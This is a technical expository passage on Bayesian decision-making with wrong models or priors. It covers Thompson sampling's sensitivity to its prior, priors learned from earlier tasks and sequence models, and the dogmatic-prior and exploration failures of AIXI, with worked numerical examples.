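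Checks of this kind can fail completely, as they do for the firm that considers every intercept. It settled at a price of 5 with a fitted intercept of 10, so it predicts average sales of $10-5=5$, which matches the real average of $12.5-7.5=5$. The firm is also right about the noise, so once the price has settled, no test on new sales at that price can reveal that its forecasts are wrong at other prices.

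Game theorists call this situation a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each player's beliefs agree with everything the player observes but may be wrong about what would happen if the player acted differently. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) extends the concept to players who worry that all their models are wrong, and shows that more informative feedback shrinks the set of outcomes that can persist. The firm could get better feedback by observing a competitor's sales at another price or by running its own trial.

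The firm has no reason to run such a trial, however. It expects to earn 24 by charging 4 and 25 by charging 5, and it expects to learn nothing from the trial because it is already certain of the slope. Charging 4 would actually earn 26, and after 25 periods at that price, average sales would be 0.5 above the firm's forecast, or 2.5 standard errors. The Bayes-optimal calculation gives the trial a negative value because the firm's prior assigns probability zero to the slope being different, which is what the trial would reveal.

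### Rival models and doubt that depends on fit

An agent can also test its model against a rival from outside the class. For the firm locked in at 2.67, a model with the true demand curve would have a higher log-likelihood than the firm's low model, by $1.67^2/2\approx 1.39$ per period. After ten periods the odds would be about a million to one in the rival's favour. For the firm that charges 5, the true demand curve would fit no better than the firm's own model, because both predict sales of 5. That firm would never switch if it required a rival to fit clearly better.

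Ba's *Robust Misspecified Models* (2026) studies an agent that switches between models. According to Dai and colleagues, who cite an earlier version, Ba characterises which misspecifications are robust globally and which only locally. For classes with a continuum of parameters, Jin finds that an agent that switches as in Ba settles on the model with the smaller learning coefficient. He and Libgober (2020), in *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability*, group Ba's approach with others in which goodness of fit decides which models survive. In their own approach, models spread according to the payoffs their users actually earn. The two criteria can favour different models even for a single firm. With a true intercept of 13.2, the high model fits better at both prices, but a firm that used the low model would earn 3.6 more per period.

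An agent can find out that its model fits badly and still not know what to do next, especially if it has no better model to switch to. Lanzani (2025) considers an agent that knows its models may all be wrong and becomes more concerned about this the worse they fit. Jin reports that such a concern can itself produce cycles. This could happen if poor fit makes the agent cautious and the cautious action yields data that its models explain well. Its concern would then fade, and it would go back to the action on which its models fit poorly. Fudenberg and Mudekereza (2026) found that a penalty on complex models can eliminate these cycles.

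A concern about misspecification that depends on how well the model fits misses the same errors as the other checks. The model of the firm that charges 5 fits perfectly, so the firm's concern would fall to zero. A designer who suspects a particular assumption can test it directly. Some bandit algorithms, for example, test whether rewards are linear in known features of the arms. The firm would need sales at more than one price to run such a test.

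## Learning the prior from earlier tasks

A firm whose hypothesis class leaves out the true demand curve can lose money forever. A wrong prior over a class that contains the truth is less serious, and there is a good case that an agent can correct it without help. Within a single task, the data shift probability towards the truth, and the reward lost along the way can be bounded. Agents also rarely face just one task. A news site chooses which headlines to show every morning, and although the articles are new each day, they come from much the same source, so earlier days are evidence about the next one. On this view, the agent can estimate the prior from data, which statisticians call empirical Bayes, and the designer only has to choose a class that contains the truth.

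### What a poor prior costs

Bayesian regret is an average over the prior, and regret in a single environment is never negative. So if the prior gives the true environment probability $p$, regret there is at most the Bayesian regret divided by $p$. This bound holds for both the Bayes-optimal policy and Thompson sampling. Since Bayesian regret over $T$ rounds grows roughly like $\sqrt T$ for a fixed number of arms, both policies' regret per round goes to zero for any fixed $p>0$.

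In *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, Liu and Li (2015) proved the sharper bound of order $\sqrt{T/p}$ for Thompson sampling with two arms and two models, and a bound of order $\sqrt{(1-p)T}$ for good priors, where $p$ is close to 1. With 10,000 rounds, the first expression is 1,000 at $p=0.01$ and the second is 10 at $p=0.99$. The upper bounds assume that no single reward is more than $s$ times as likely under one model as under the other, and their constants grow with $s$.

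The matching lower bound for a poor prior comes from a problem in which the agent's preferred arm gives no information about which model is true. Arm 2 gives a reward with probability 1/2 under both models. Arm 1 gives a reward with probability $1/2+\Delta$ under the true model and $1/2-\Delta$ under the false one, where $\Delta=1/\sqrt{8pT}$. An agent that mostly believes the false model mostly pulls arm 2. At its initial belief, it would pull arm 1 about $pT$ times over the whole horizon, and each pull adds on average about $8\Delta^2=1/(pT)$ to the log-odds of the true model. The total is about 1, which multiplies the odds by less than 3.

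With $T=10{,}000$ and $p=0.01$, $\Delta$ is 0.035, and an agent that never tried arm 1 would lose about 354. The theorem guarantees only that the loss is at least 4.2, because its constant is $1/(168\sqrt2)$. It establishes how regret scales with $T$ and $p$, but leaves the size of the regret in this problem uncertain by a factor of more than eighty.

The proof uses the fact that, if $\theta$ is the true model, the expected value of $1/b_{t+1}(\theta)$ equals $1/b_t(\theta)$, whichever arm the agent pulls. So although early bad luck can make a poor prior worse, the posterior probability of the true model has at most a one in ten chance of ever falling to a tenth of its starting value.

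The lower bounds still hold for larger classes, but the upper bound that Liu and Li derive from earlier work has $p$ instead of $\sqrt p$ in the denominator. They conjecture that $\sqrt p$ is correct for larger classes too.

### When the prior is only slightly wrong

A reader may leave a news site after ten recommendations, so a guarantee about the long run is of little use to it. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, bound the loss at every horizon. They measure the error in the prior by the total variation distance $\varepsilon$, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two priors give to the same event. Let $B$ be the largest possible gap between the mean rewards of the best and worst arms. On tasks drawn from the true prior, the expected total reward of Thompson sampling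 with the wrong prior differs from that of Thompson sampling with the right one by at most

$$2\,T^2\,\varepsilon\,B.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $B=1$, the bound is 2 out of a possible 10 for a ten-round task and 8 out of 20 for a twenty-round task. At fifty rounds it reaches the maximum possible value, 50, so it is uninformative for tasks of that length or longer.

The proof compares two copies of the algorithm, one with each prior, on the same tasks. Thompson sampling draws one hypothesis from its posterior, so after any given history the two copies' action probabilities differ by no more than their posteriors do. The posteriors can differ completely after some histories, but such histories are rare under the right prior. Suppose the right prior gives some hypothesis probability 0.01 and the wrong prior gives it zero. In the one task in a hundred where the hypothesis is true, enough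 data will drive the posteriors as far apart as possible. In the other ninety-nine they end up almost the same, so the average distance is about 0.01. In general, the average distance is at most $2\varepsilon$ at each round. The chance that the copies choose different actions at some point in $T$ rounds is therefore at most $2T\varepsilon$, and once they do, the loss is at most $B$ per round for at most $T$ rounds.

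The argument works for any algorithm whose action probabilities change by at most $n$ times the change in its posterior. Simchowitz and colleagues call such algorithms $n$-Monte Carlo, because every algorithm that chooses its action from $n$ posterior samples has the property. The bound becomes $2nT^2\varepsilon B$. They also construct priors for which the loss is about $nT^2\varepsilon/2$ for a version of Thompson sampling that draws $n$ samples and takes the arm with the highest sampled mean. The construction needs many more arms than rounds and an $\varepsilon$ much smaller than $1/(nT)$. For $n=1$, the loss is about what would result if the wrong prior caused an irreversible mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each round, since the number of rounds remaining, summed over all $T$ rounds, is about $T^2/2$.

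The factor $T^2$ is less of a concern for an exact planner, which follows the Bayes-optimal policy for its prior. For a fixed policy, regret averaged over a prior is linear in the prior and lies between 0 and $TB$. Replacing one prior by another at distance $\varepsilon$ therefore changes the policy's average regret by at most $TB\varepsilon$. Applying this bound to the Bayes-optimal policies for the wrong and right priors shows that planning with the wrong prior adds at most $2TB\varepsilon$ to average regret. This bound is 0.2 in the ten-round example, and with the same $\varepsilon$ it is 2 per cent of the maximum regret at any horizon. An exact planner is therefore safer than Thompson sampling against a small error in the prior, at least in the worst case, but not against a large one like that of the planner with the Beta$(40,60)$ prior.

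The same step helps Thompson sampling at long horizons. Russo and Van Roy showed in 2016 that with a correct prior and rewards between 0 and 1, Thompson sampling's Bayesian regret is at most $\sqrt{KT\ln K/2}$. A prior that is off by $\varepsilon$ adds at most $T\varepsilon$. For ten arms, 1,000 rounds and $\varepsilon=0.01$, regret is then at most $107+10=117$, whereas $2T^2\varepsilon$ is 20,000. At ten rounds, $2T^2\varepsilon$ is only 2, while the first term alone exceeds 10.

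### Why diffuse priors usually work

Agrawal and Goyal's bound for Thompson sampling with a uniform prior over a coin's chance of heads holds on every Bernoulli bandit, even though that prior poorly matches almost any particular source of coins. Cai, Namkoong and colleagues (2024), in *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data*, explain why this is compatible with the pessimistic results. The familiar guarantees fix the problem and let $T$ grow, whereas the sensitivity bounds let the hardest problem change with $T$, and the prior probability of the truth, $p$, can shrink as the horizon gets longer. When $p=1/T$, Liu and Li's $\sqrt{T/p}$ equals $T$.

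How hypotheses relate to each other also matters. Liu and Li treat them as unrelated, so evidence for one need not support any other. A uniform prior over a coin's bias gives probability zero to a bias of exactly 0.6, but it gives probability 0.1 to the range from 0.55 to 0.65, where every coin is better than a safe arm that pays 0.5. The agent does well once its posterior concentrates near the true bias.

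A diffuse prior does not by itself guarantee good performance, as the title of Honda and Takemura's *Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Gaussian Bandits Depends on Priors* (2013) indicates. Trouble can arise when the variance is unknown. Suppose an agent has one arm with a known mean and a better arm whose rewards are normal with unknown mean and variance $\sigma^2$. It pulls the better arm twice, and both rewards happen to fall about 1 below the known arm's mean and only $d=0.01$ apart. The rewards look almost noiseless, so the agent becomes confident that the arm is bad.

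Two standard uninformative priors over the mean and variance have densities proportional to $1/\sigma^2$ (the reference prior) and $1/\sigma^3$ (Jeffreys prior). Under the reference prior, the chance per round that Thompson sampling draws a mean high enough to retry the arm is $d/2\pi$, or about 1 in 630. Under the Jeffreys prior it is $d^2/16$, or 1 in 160,000. Gaps this small are unusual, but averaged over all gaps, the wait before the next try, capped at the horizon $T$, grows like $\ln T$ under the reference prior and like $\sqrt T$ under the Jeffreys prior. A uniform prior over the mean and variance also seems to assume very little. It needs at least four initial pulls, but its posterior has heavier tails, and the average wait stays bounded.

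### Estimating the prior

An agent can learn a prior by exploring deliberately in some early tasks, estimating the distribution of environments from the results, and then running its usual algorithm with that estimate as its prior. The early exploration must be deliberate because an agent like the one with the Beta$(40,60)$ prior would never try the risky arm on its own.

Simchowitz and colleagues estimate a Beta prior by pulling the same arm at least twice in a task and recording the number of successes. One pull per task would reveal only the mean, $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, which is 0.4 for both Beta$(0.8,1.2)$ and Beta$(40,60)$. With two pulls, the chance that both succeed is 0.24 under the first prior and 0.16 under the second. After 400 tasks the observed frequency has a standard error of about 0.02, so the agent can tell the two priors apart. If each pull loses 0.1 units of reward in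 expectation, this exploration loses at most 80 units. If the prior turns out to be Beta$(0.8,1.2)$, trying the arm once is worth 0.26 more per task than never trying it, so the agent makes up the loss within about 310 further tasks, but exploring is not worthwhile if it expects only fifty more.

For $K$ arms with independent Beta priors, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the estimate is within total variation distance $\varepsilon$ of the truth, with probability at least $1-\delta$, after a number of tasks of order

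$$\frac{K^2\ln(K/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The constant depends on the true prior. For normal rewards and a normal prior that allows correlations between arms, $K^2$ becomes $K^4$, because the agent must estimate every correlation. If it knows the covariances, $K^2$ is enough.

Combined with the sensitivity bounds, these rates show that the number of tasks guaranteed to suffice depends heavily on the algorithm that will use the prior. To guarantee that Thompson sampling loses no more than a tenth of the maximum reward in a ten-round task, $2T^2\varepsilon$ must be at most 1, so $\varepsilon$ must be at most 0.005 and $1/\varepsilon^2$ at least 40,000. For the same guarantee, the exact planner's bound requires only that $\varepsilon$ be at most 0.05 at any horizon, so $1/\varepsilon^2$ must be at least 400.

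In experiments, learned priors helped after far fewer tasks than the worst-case bounds would suggest. In one experiment by Simchowitz and colleagues, each task had six arms, ten rounds and normal rewards. The arms' means formed two groups of three, with a correlation of 0.9 within each group. Pulling one arm therefore shifts the estimates for the other two in its group almost as much as its own, which matters a good deal with only ten pulls. Thompson sampling with a learned mean and covariance soon overtook Thompson sampling with a wrong prior that treated the arms as independent. After 5,000 exploratory tasks, the learned prior performed about as well as the true one.

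A second learner estimated only the mean and assumed independent arms. Simchowitz and colleagues describe it as essentially the algorithm that Kveton and colleagues proposed in *Meta-Thompson Sampling* (2021). It also soon beat the wrong prior, but its performance levelled off well below that of the learner that estimated correlations. More tasks could not close this gap, because every prior it could learn treated the arms as independent. Kveton and colleagues had proved a sensitivity bound that is quadratic in the horizon, for independent arms with a known prior variance. The general bound is tighter even in that setting, by a factor of at least $\sqrt K$ in the error term.

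The published learning curves somewhat overstate how well both learners perform, because each point uses the exploration length that had worked best up to then. An agent would have to choose that length in advance.

Another experiment shows how much the algorithm can matter even with a perfect prior. It had twenty arms, ten rounds and sixteen possible tasks with deterministic rewards. Four of the tasks had a combined probability of 0.9. Four arms never paid much but could quickly identify the task. Thompson sampling never pulled these arms, because none of them is the best arm under any hypothesis. Learning the prior only narrowed its first choice from sixteen arms to four. The knowledge gradient algorithm, which calculates how much one observation would improve the next decision, did pull the identifying arms. With the true prior, it did much better than every version of Thompson sampling,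 and with a learned prior it soon did nearly as well as with the true one.

Yet the sensitivity theorem guarantees almost nothing for this better algorithm. By the formula of Simchowitz and colleagues, their implementation is $n$-Monte Carlo with $n=20\times10\times23=4{,}600$. At ten rounds, the bound is informative only if the prior is within about 0.00001 of the true prior. The experiment gives no sign that the algorithm is this sensitive to its prior, so the bound is probably very loose here.

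The learned prior in this experiment could give zero probability to a task that was in fact possible. It set the probability of each task to the fraction of exploratory rounds in which the agent had identified that task. Each of the twelve rare tasks had probability 1/120, so even if the agent identified every task it met, a given rare task would have a 19 per cent chance of never appearing in 200 exploratory rounds. Its estimated probability would then be zero, and the agent would have the same problems as whenever the true environment is outside its hypothesis class. The error is easy to miss because it is less than 0.01 in total variation, which averages over tasks. Starting every count at one instead of zero would avoid the problem for the sixteen tasks on the list.

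### Sequence models as learned priors

The usual methods for estimating a prior require a family of priors with a few parameters, which is awkward when the useful prior information is the text of a headline. Cai and colleagues instead use records of past tasks to train a sequence model, which predicts an arm's next outcome from its description and earlier outcomes. The model contains a prior implicitly, because to predict well it must learn how much to rely on the headline and how quickly to revise its forecast as clicks come in.

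The next forecast alone is not enough to explore with, as the all-or-nothing machine and the coin of chance 0.4 showed. What distinguishes them is how the model's later forecasts respond to earlier outcomes. Cai and colleagues use this to carry out Thompson sampling without an explicit posterior:

1. For each arm, the program generates an outcome for a round it has not observed, adds that outcome to the history as if it were real, and repeats until no outcomes are missing.
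2. It averages the real and generated outcomes for each arm and pulls the arm with the highest average.
3. It records the real outcome, discards the generated ones and starts again.

Suppose a model updates as a Beta prior would, and its forecast for an arm after two successes and a failure is 3/5. Its next forecast is 4/6 if it generates a success and 3/6 if it generates a failure. Early generated outcomes make later outcomes of the same kind more likely, so different runs end at different averages. Over a long run, the average behaves like a draw from Beta$(3,2)$, which is the draw Thompson sampling uses.

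Two shortcuts performed poorly in the experiments of Cai and colleagues. The first, used by some earlier methods, generates a single next reward for each arm and chooses the arm with the highest. With two coins whose chances the agent knows to be 0.6 and 0.5, this rule picks the worse coin 45 per cent of the time forever (with ties broken at random). The second averages many separate draws of each arm's next reward. It explores too little, because the average converges to the current forecast and the agent no longer explores deliberately.

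Their main theorem bounds regret in terms of how well the model predicts. Let $\ell(\hat p)$ be the model's average log-loss over the whole sequence of $T$ outcomes for one arm, and let $\ell(p^*)$ be the loss of a perfect predictor. If the arms are independent and the order of an arm's outcomes carries no information, then with rewards between 0 and 1

$$\text{regret per round}\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{K\ln K}{2T}}+\sqrt{\frac K2\big(\ell(\hat p)-\ell(p^*)\big)}.$$

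The proof treats the sequence model as a simulator. In the simulated world, the algorithm is exact Thompson sampling with a correct prior, which gives the first term. The second term bounds the difference in regret between the simulated and real worlds, by the same reasoning that gave $T\varepsilon$ above. The agent's choices determine which outcomes it sees, but they don't change the KL divergence between the real and simulated distributions of the complete outcome table, so prediction errors don't compound as the agent acts on them.

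The theorem's bound is useful only when the model's excess loss is very small. With ten arms and 500 rounds, the first term is 0.15. Keeping the second term below 0.1 requires an excess loss of at most 0.002, summed over all 500 predictions. If the total excess loss is 0.2, or 0.0004 per prediction, the second term reaches 1 and the bound is vacuous.

If only the prior is wrong, the excess loss is at most the KL divergence from the true prior to the learned one, however long the task. If the likelihood is also wrong, the excess loss generally grows with $T$. For example, if a coin lands heads with probability 0.6 and the model keeps predicting 0.4, the excess loss is 0.081 per toss, or about 40 over 500 tosses. The bound holds for any model, but at long horizons it is informative only if nearly all of the model's error is in the prior.

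The second term does not shrink as $T$ grows, and an example from Cai and colleagues shows that no analysis could make it shrink in general. A safe arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2. A risky arm gives the same reward with probability 3/4 or 1/4, each equally likely, but the learned prior assigns the 3/4 case a probability of only $1/T^2$. In a task of 100 rounds, the chance that Thompson sampling ever tries the risky arm is at most about 1 per cent. When the risky arm is the better one, the agent therefore nearly always loses an expected 1/4 per round for the whole task. The example shows that the loss persists, but not that the bound is the right size, because for these two arms the second term is about 1.4, which is more than the largest possible regret per round.

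An informative prior helps through the same mechanism that causes this failure. The agent almost never pulls an arm that is almost certainly inferior under the prior. Suppose a site has 1,000 articles and 5,000 rounds, and the headlines narrow the articles to ten plausible candidates on average. Cai and colleagues show that accurate screening like this lowers their bound on regret per round from 0.83 to 0.28. When the screening is wrong, the agent collects no data on the articles it has ruled out.

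In their simulations with artificial data, the true prior was a mixture of two Beta distributions, and a flexible neural network had nearly the same regret as Thompson sampling with that prior. Models restricted to a single Beta prior gave noticeably worse uncertainty estimates. In simulations with about 11,000 news articles, models that used the headlines had the lowest regret, but they were only modestly better than Thompson sampling with a uniform prior, which already worked adequately.

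*Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to agents that see a description of each user before choosing an action. The agent fills in the missing outcomes, fits a rule from users to actions on the completed data, and follows that rule for one round. The penalty for imperfect prediction is $\sqrt{2(\ell(\hat p)-\ell(p^*))}$, where $\ell$ now sums the loss over all arms. For the same total excess loss, this is twice the earlier penalty, and it also does not vanish as $T$ grows. The first term depends on how uncertain the best rule's choices are, given the users and the prior information, so it can be small even when the set of possible rules is infinite.

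The contextual theorem also assumes that the agent knows the distribution of users. In simulations with ten actions and 500 rounds, the method had lower regret than greedy and randomised rules that used the same sequence model. Zhang and colleagues found that models with lower prediction loss led to lower regret, as the theorem suggests.

### When the next task is unlike the earlier ones

All of these guarantees assume that future tasks come from the same distribution as past ones. In the bounds for sequence models, $\ell(\hat p)$ is the loss on the tasks the agent will face. A designer can estimate it from held-out past tasks only if the distribution has not changed. Cai and colleagues tested their model on news articles it had not seen in training, but these came from the same dataset, so the results give little evidence about how it would perform on articles from a different source.

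Past records may also be incomplete in ways that carry earlier mistakes into the new model. The training procedure ideally uses the outcomes of every action in every past task, but a real site has outcomes only for the articles it showed. Cai and colleagues suggest resampling to fill the gaps, and they list limited data and the influence of earlier selection policies among the open problems. If the earlier policy showed an unusual kind of article only when other information predicted success, a model trained on those records may overestimate how well that kind performs. If the policy never showed that kind, the model has to extrapolate.

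One precaution is to give the learned prior 99 per cent of the weight and a diffuse prior the remaining 1 per cent, which is a simple case of keeping several models. On familiar tasks this raises the log-loss by at most about 0.01 over the whole sequence. On unfamiliar tasks the loss is at most $\ln 100\approx4.6$ more than that of the diffuse prior alone. If a risky arm that pays 1 or 0 is almost certainly worse under the learned prior than a safe arm that pays 0.5, and the diffuse prior is uniform over the risky arm's probability of paying 1, Thompson sampling will at first try the risky arm about once in 200 rounds. That is soon enough to discover a mistake in a task of 10,000 rounds, but in a ten-round task the chance of trying the arm at all is about 5 per cent. At any horizon, the precaution covers only environments that the diffuse prior includes.

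## Making the hypothesis class large enough to contain the truth

A learned prior, even one mixed with a diffuse prior, helps only within a hypothesis class that someone has chosen. Ray Solomonoff in the 1960s and Marcus Hutter from 2000 proposed a way to make that choice almost unnecessary. The agent gives positive prior weight to every environment that a computer program could simulate, including environments with hidden states, long memories, randomness and rules that change over time. If a program could simulate the real world, the class contains the truth and so isn't misspecified. The firm that was certain of the wrong slope would have had the true demand curve among its hypotheses.

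Making the hypothesis class large enough to contain the truth works well for prediction. But an agent that also has to act can still keep making mistakes forever, because it may never collect the data that would reveal which hypothesis is true.

### Prediction with a universal mixture

Solomonoff's prior favours simple environments. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(\nu)$ of an environment $\nu$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed universal Turing machine, an idealised general-purpose computer. The prior weight is $b_0(\nu)=2^{-K(\nu)}$, and averaging all the environments' forecasts with these weights gives the universal mixture

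$$\xi(x\mid a)=\sum_\nu 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x\mid a),$$

where $x$ is a string of observations and rewards and $a$ is the string of actions. Other positive weights that sum to at most 1 also give a universal mixture. No program can list exactly the computable environments, as Kusum (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, so the class also includes some that a program can only approximate from below.

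Every term in the sum is at least zero, so $\xi(x\mid a)\ge 2^{-K(\mu)}\mu(x\mid a)$ for the true environment $\mu$. Taking logarithms shows that the mixture's total log-loss exceeds that of $\mu$ by at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$, however long the data. If the shortest description of $\mu$ takes 1,000 bits, the total excess is at most about 693 nats, or less than 0.0007 per observation over a million observations. The bound of $\ln 100$ for the 1 per cent diffuse prior follows in the same way. The choice of Turing machine matters little here, because switching machines changes $K$ by at most the length of a program that translates between them.

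The bound requires the prior to give the truth itself positive probability. A prior can do this for every member of a class only if the class is countable, as the class of computable environments is. In a larger class, the most a prior can do for every member is to give positive weight to each of its neighbourhoods, and that may not be enough. In an example that David Freedman published in 1963, the data are whole numbers and the prior ranges over all distributions on them. The truth is a geometric distribution with parameter 1/4. The prior gives positive weight to every neighbourhood of it, yet the posterior converges to the geometric distribution with parameter 3/4. Persi Diaconis and Freedman showed in 1986 that this can also happen in a practical-looking problem, estimating the centre of a symmetric distribution of unknown shape. With a standard prior over the shapes, the posterior can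 concentrate around wrong values of the centre.

The neighbourhoods in such examples contain distributions that give common outcomes nearly the right probabilities. Such a distribution can still give rare outcomes far too little probability, which makes its KL divergence from the truth large. Lorraine Schwartz proved in 1965 that the posterior converges to the truth, in the sense of getting the probabilities of common outcomes right, if the prior gives positive weight to the distributions within any positive KL divergence of the truth, however small. A uniform prior over a coin's chance of heads meets this condition, but a designer has to check it for priors over infinite-dimensional classes.

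### AIXI

Hutter's agent AIXI applies the Bayes-optimal calculation to the universal mixture. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\gamma_k$ be the discount weight on step $k$. The value of a policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ after a history $h_t$ is

$$V^\pi_\nu(h_t)=\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb E^\pi_\nu\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma_k r_k\,\Big|\,h_t\Big],\qquad \Gamma_t=\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma_k.$$

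Dividing by $\Gamma_t$ puts the value on the scale of one step's reward, so a reward of 0.3 at every step forever has a value of 0.3. AIXI follows the policy with the highest $V^\pi_\xi$. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward under the universal prior, although others may get more reward in a particular environment.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) proves that AIXI is not even limit computable, so no program can produce a series of guesses that always settles on AIXI's action. For any chosen $\varepsilon$, a program can produce guesses that settle on a policy whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of AIXI's, but it gives no signal when they have settled.

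Hutter conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal, in addition to being optimal on average. A policy $\pi$ is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment $\mu$ of the class, the gap $V^*_\mu(h_t)-V^\pi_\mu(h_t)$ goes to zero, where $V^*_\mu$ is the value of the best policy from that point on. In the strong version the gap itself goes to zero with probability one, in the weak version its average over time does, and in the version "in mean" its expected value goes to zero. As Lattimore and Hutter (2011) recount in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior is weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments.

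AIXI learns to predict the value of its own policy correctly, but it may never learn the value of policies it doesn't follow.

### The dogmatic prior

For example, suppose an agent's current behaviour gives a reward of 0.3 per step. The agent assigns probability 0.8 to the hypothesis that any deviation leads to a reward of 0 per step forever, and 0.2 to the hypothesis that it leads to a reward of 1 per step forever. Deviating has an expected reward of 0.2 per step, so the agent carries on as before. Both hypotheses predict exactly the data it then sees, so Bayes' rule leaves their probabilities unchanged and the agent never deviates. If the second hypothesis is true, the agent gets 0.7 less reward per step than it could, forever, even though its hypothesis class contains the truth with prior probability 0.2.

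Unlike the planner with the Beta$(40,60)$ prior, this agent would not explore even with a longer horizon, because deviating puts all later reward at risk. The general bound on the loss from a poor prior doesn't rule this out. The Bayesian regret stays at $0.2\times0.7=0.14$ per step, and dividing it by the truth's prior probability of 0.2 gives 0.7, the agent's actual loss per step.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, built the same trap into a universal mixture. Their construction starts from any universal mixture $\xi$, any computable policy $\pi$ and any $\varepsilon>0$:

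1. Define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$. After the first deviation it pays 0 forever. A program can approximate $\nu$ from below because it can do so for $\xi$ and can compute $\pi$, so $\nu$ is in the class.
2. Form the new mixture $\xi'=\tfrac12\nu+\tfrac\varepsilon2\xi$. It contains $\xi$, so it still gives positive weight to every environment in the class.
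3. Let the agent follow $\pi$. Since $\nu$ and $\xi$ give the same probability to everything that it sees, their posterior weights stay at $\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}$ and $\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$.
4. Compare the actions. Continuing with $\pi$ is worth at least $V^\pi_\xi$. Deviating pays 0 under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, so it is worth at most $\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$, which is less than $\varepsilon$.

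The next action of $\pi$ is therefore the only optimal one as long as $V^\pi_\xi$ stays above $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.25$ the two weights are 0.8 and 0.2, as in the small example. The agent keeps learning from what it encounters while following $\pi$, and it deviates only if it comes to expect very little reward from $\pi$. Leike and Hutter call this prior dogmatic because the agent conforms to an arbitrary policy to avoid the punishment.

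The same prior is harmless for prediction. With $\varepsilon=0.25$, the dogmatic mixture's total log-loss exceeds that of $\xi$ by at most $\ln 5\approx1.6$, for any actions and any data. A change that barely worsens prediction can therefore permanently determine an agent's behaviour, so AIXI has no counterpart to the theorem that the choice of Turing machine hardly matters.

Leike and Hutter draw several consequences. For any computable policy, some universal mixture makes AIXI perform within $\varepsilon$ of that policy in every environment. A dogmatic prior can hold AIXI on any bandit arm that pays something, or in any loop of an MDP that does. If a task pays 1 for each correctly predicted bit, AIXI can get stuck on a policy that predicts only every third bit correctly, and random guessing would do better. (With a horizon of a single step, the threat of later punishment has no force and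 AIXI predicts well.)

The dogmatic prior also affects Legg and Hutter's proposed measure of intelligence, which scores a policy by its value under the universal mixture. AIXI gets the highest score by definition. But an AIXI built on one mixture can score arbitrarily close to the minimum under another, and under at least one mixture, doing nothing scores almost the maximum.

Hutter also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But this doesn't distinguish AIXI, because every policy is Pareto optimal in a class this large. Wherever two policies would act differently, some environment in the class gives reward 1 forever after the first policy's action and 0 forever after the second's, and another does the reverse.

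The theorem doesn't show that typical universal priors are dogmatic, so a defender of AIXI can fairly reply that nobody would choose such a prior. This reply requires a criterion that separates natural Turing machines from unnatural ones, and Leike and Hutter report that attempts to find one have failed. Requiring short translations to and from a reference machine only moves the problem to the choice of the reference machine.

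### Ordinary priors that stop exploring

A Bayesian agent can also stop exploring too early without any dogma in its prior. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give an example with two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. Action 0 always pays 1/2. Action 1 pays 0 before some unknown step $i$ and 1 from then on. The prior gives probability 1/2 to the hypothesis that action 1 never starts to pay, and $\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$ to each starting step $i=0,1,2,\dots$

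At step 0, trying action 1 once and keeping it if it gives a reward is worth $0.25+0.75\times0.9\times0.5=0.5875$, compared with 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent explores. Suppose it tries action 1 again at step 100 and gets no reward. The probability that action 1 never gives a reward is then $102/103$. Any plan that includes a further try is worth at most $\frac{102}{103}\times0.45+\frac{1}{103}\approx0.455$, so the agent takes action 0 forever. By the same formula, a failed try at step 8 or later also ends exploration. If action 1 starts to give a reward at step 200, the agent will get half the reward it could from then on.

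The agent stops trying because discounting keeps its effective horizon, the stretch of future rewards that matter to its choices, at a few dozen steps, while the chance that another try will succeed keeps shrinking. It is not avoiding a large loss, since a failed try loses only one step's reward here. Leike and Hutter note that neither kind of failure occurs in ergodic MDPs, where the agent can always get back to any state, if the effective horizon grows without limit. The Bayes-optimal policy is then strongly asymptotically optimal.

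### Agents that keep exploring

Thompson sampling avoids both traps because it sometimes acts on unlikely hypotheses. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) studies a version that draws a new environment from the posterior once every effective horizon, and proves that it is asymptotically optimal in mean for any countable class that contains the truth. In the small example, each draw has a 0.2 chance of selecting the hypothesis that deviating gives a reward of 1, so the agent has a 0.99 chance of deviating at least once in twenty draws.

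In the proof, the posterior probability of the true environment never goes to zero, so Thompson sampling keeps drawing the true environment and following its best policy for a while each time. Any other hypothesis that stays plausible must correctly predict what happens under that policy and under its own best policy, which the agent follows whenever it draws that hypothesis. In the long run, the best policy for whichever hypothesis the agent draws is therefore nearly optimal in the true environment. The argument divides by prior probabilities, so it doesn't cover uncountable classes, where the true environment usually has prior probability zero.

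Lattimore and Hutter added deliberate exploration to a Bayes-optimal agent similar to AIXI. They proved that the resulting agent is weakly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments for some discount functions, including the usual geometric discounting. For other discount functions no such agent exists, and no computable agent is asymptotically optimal in all of these environments.

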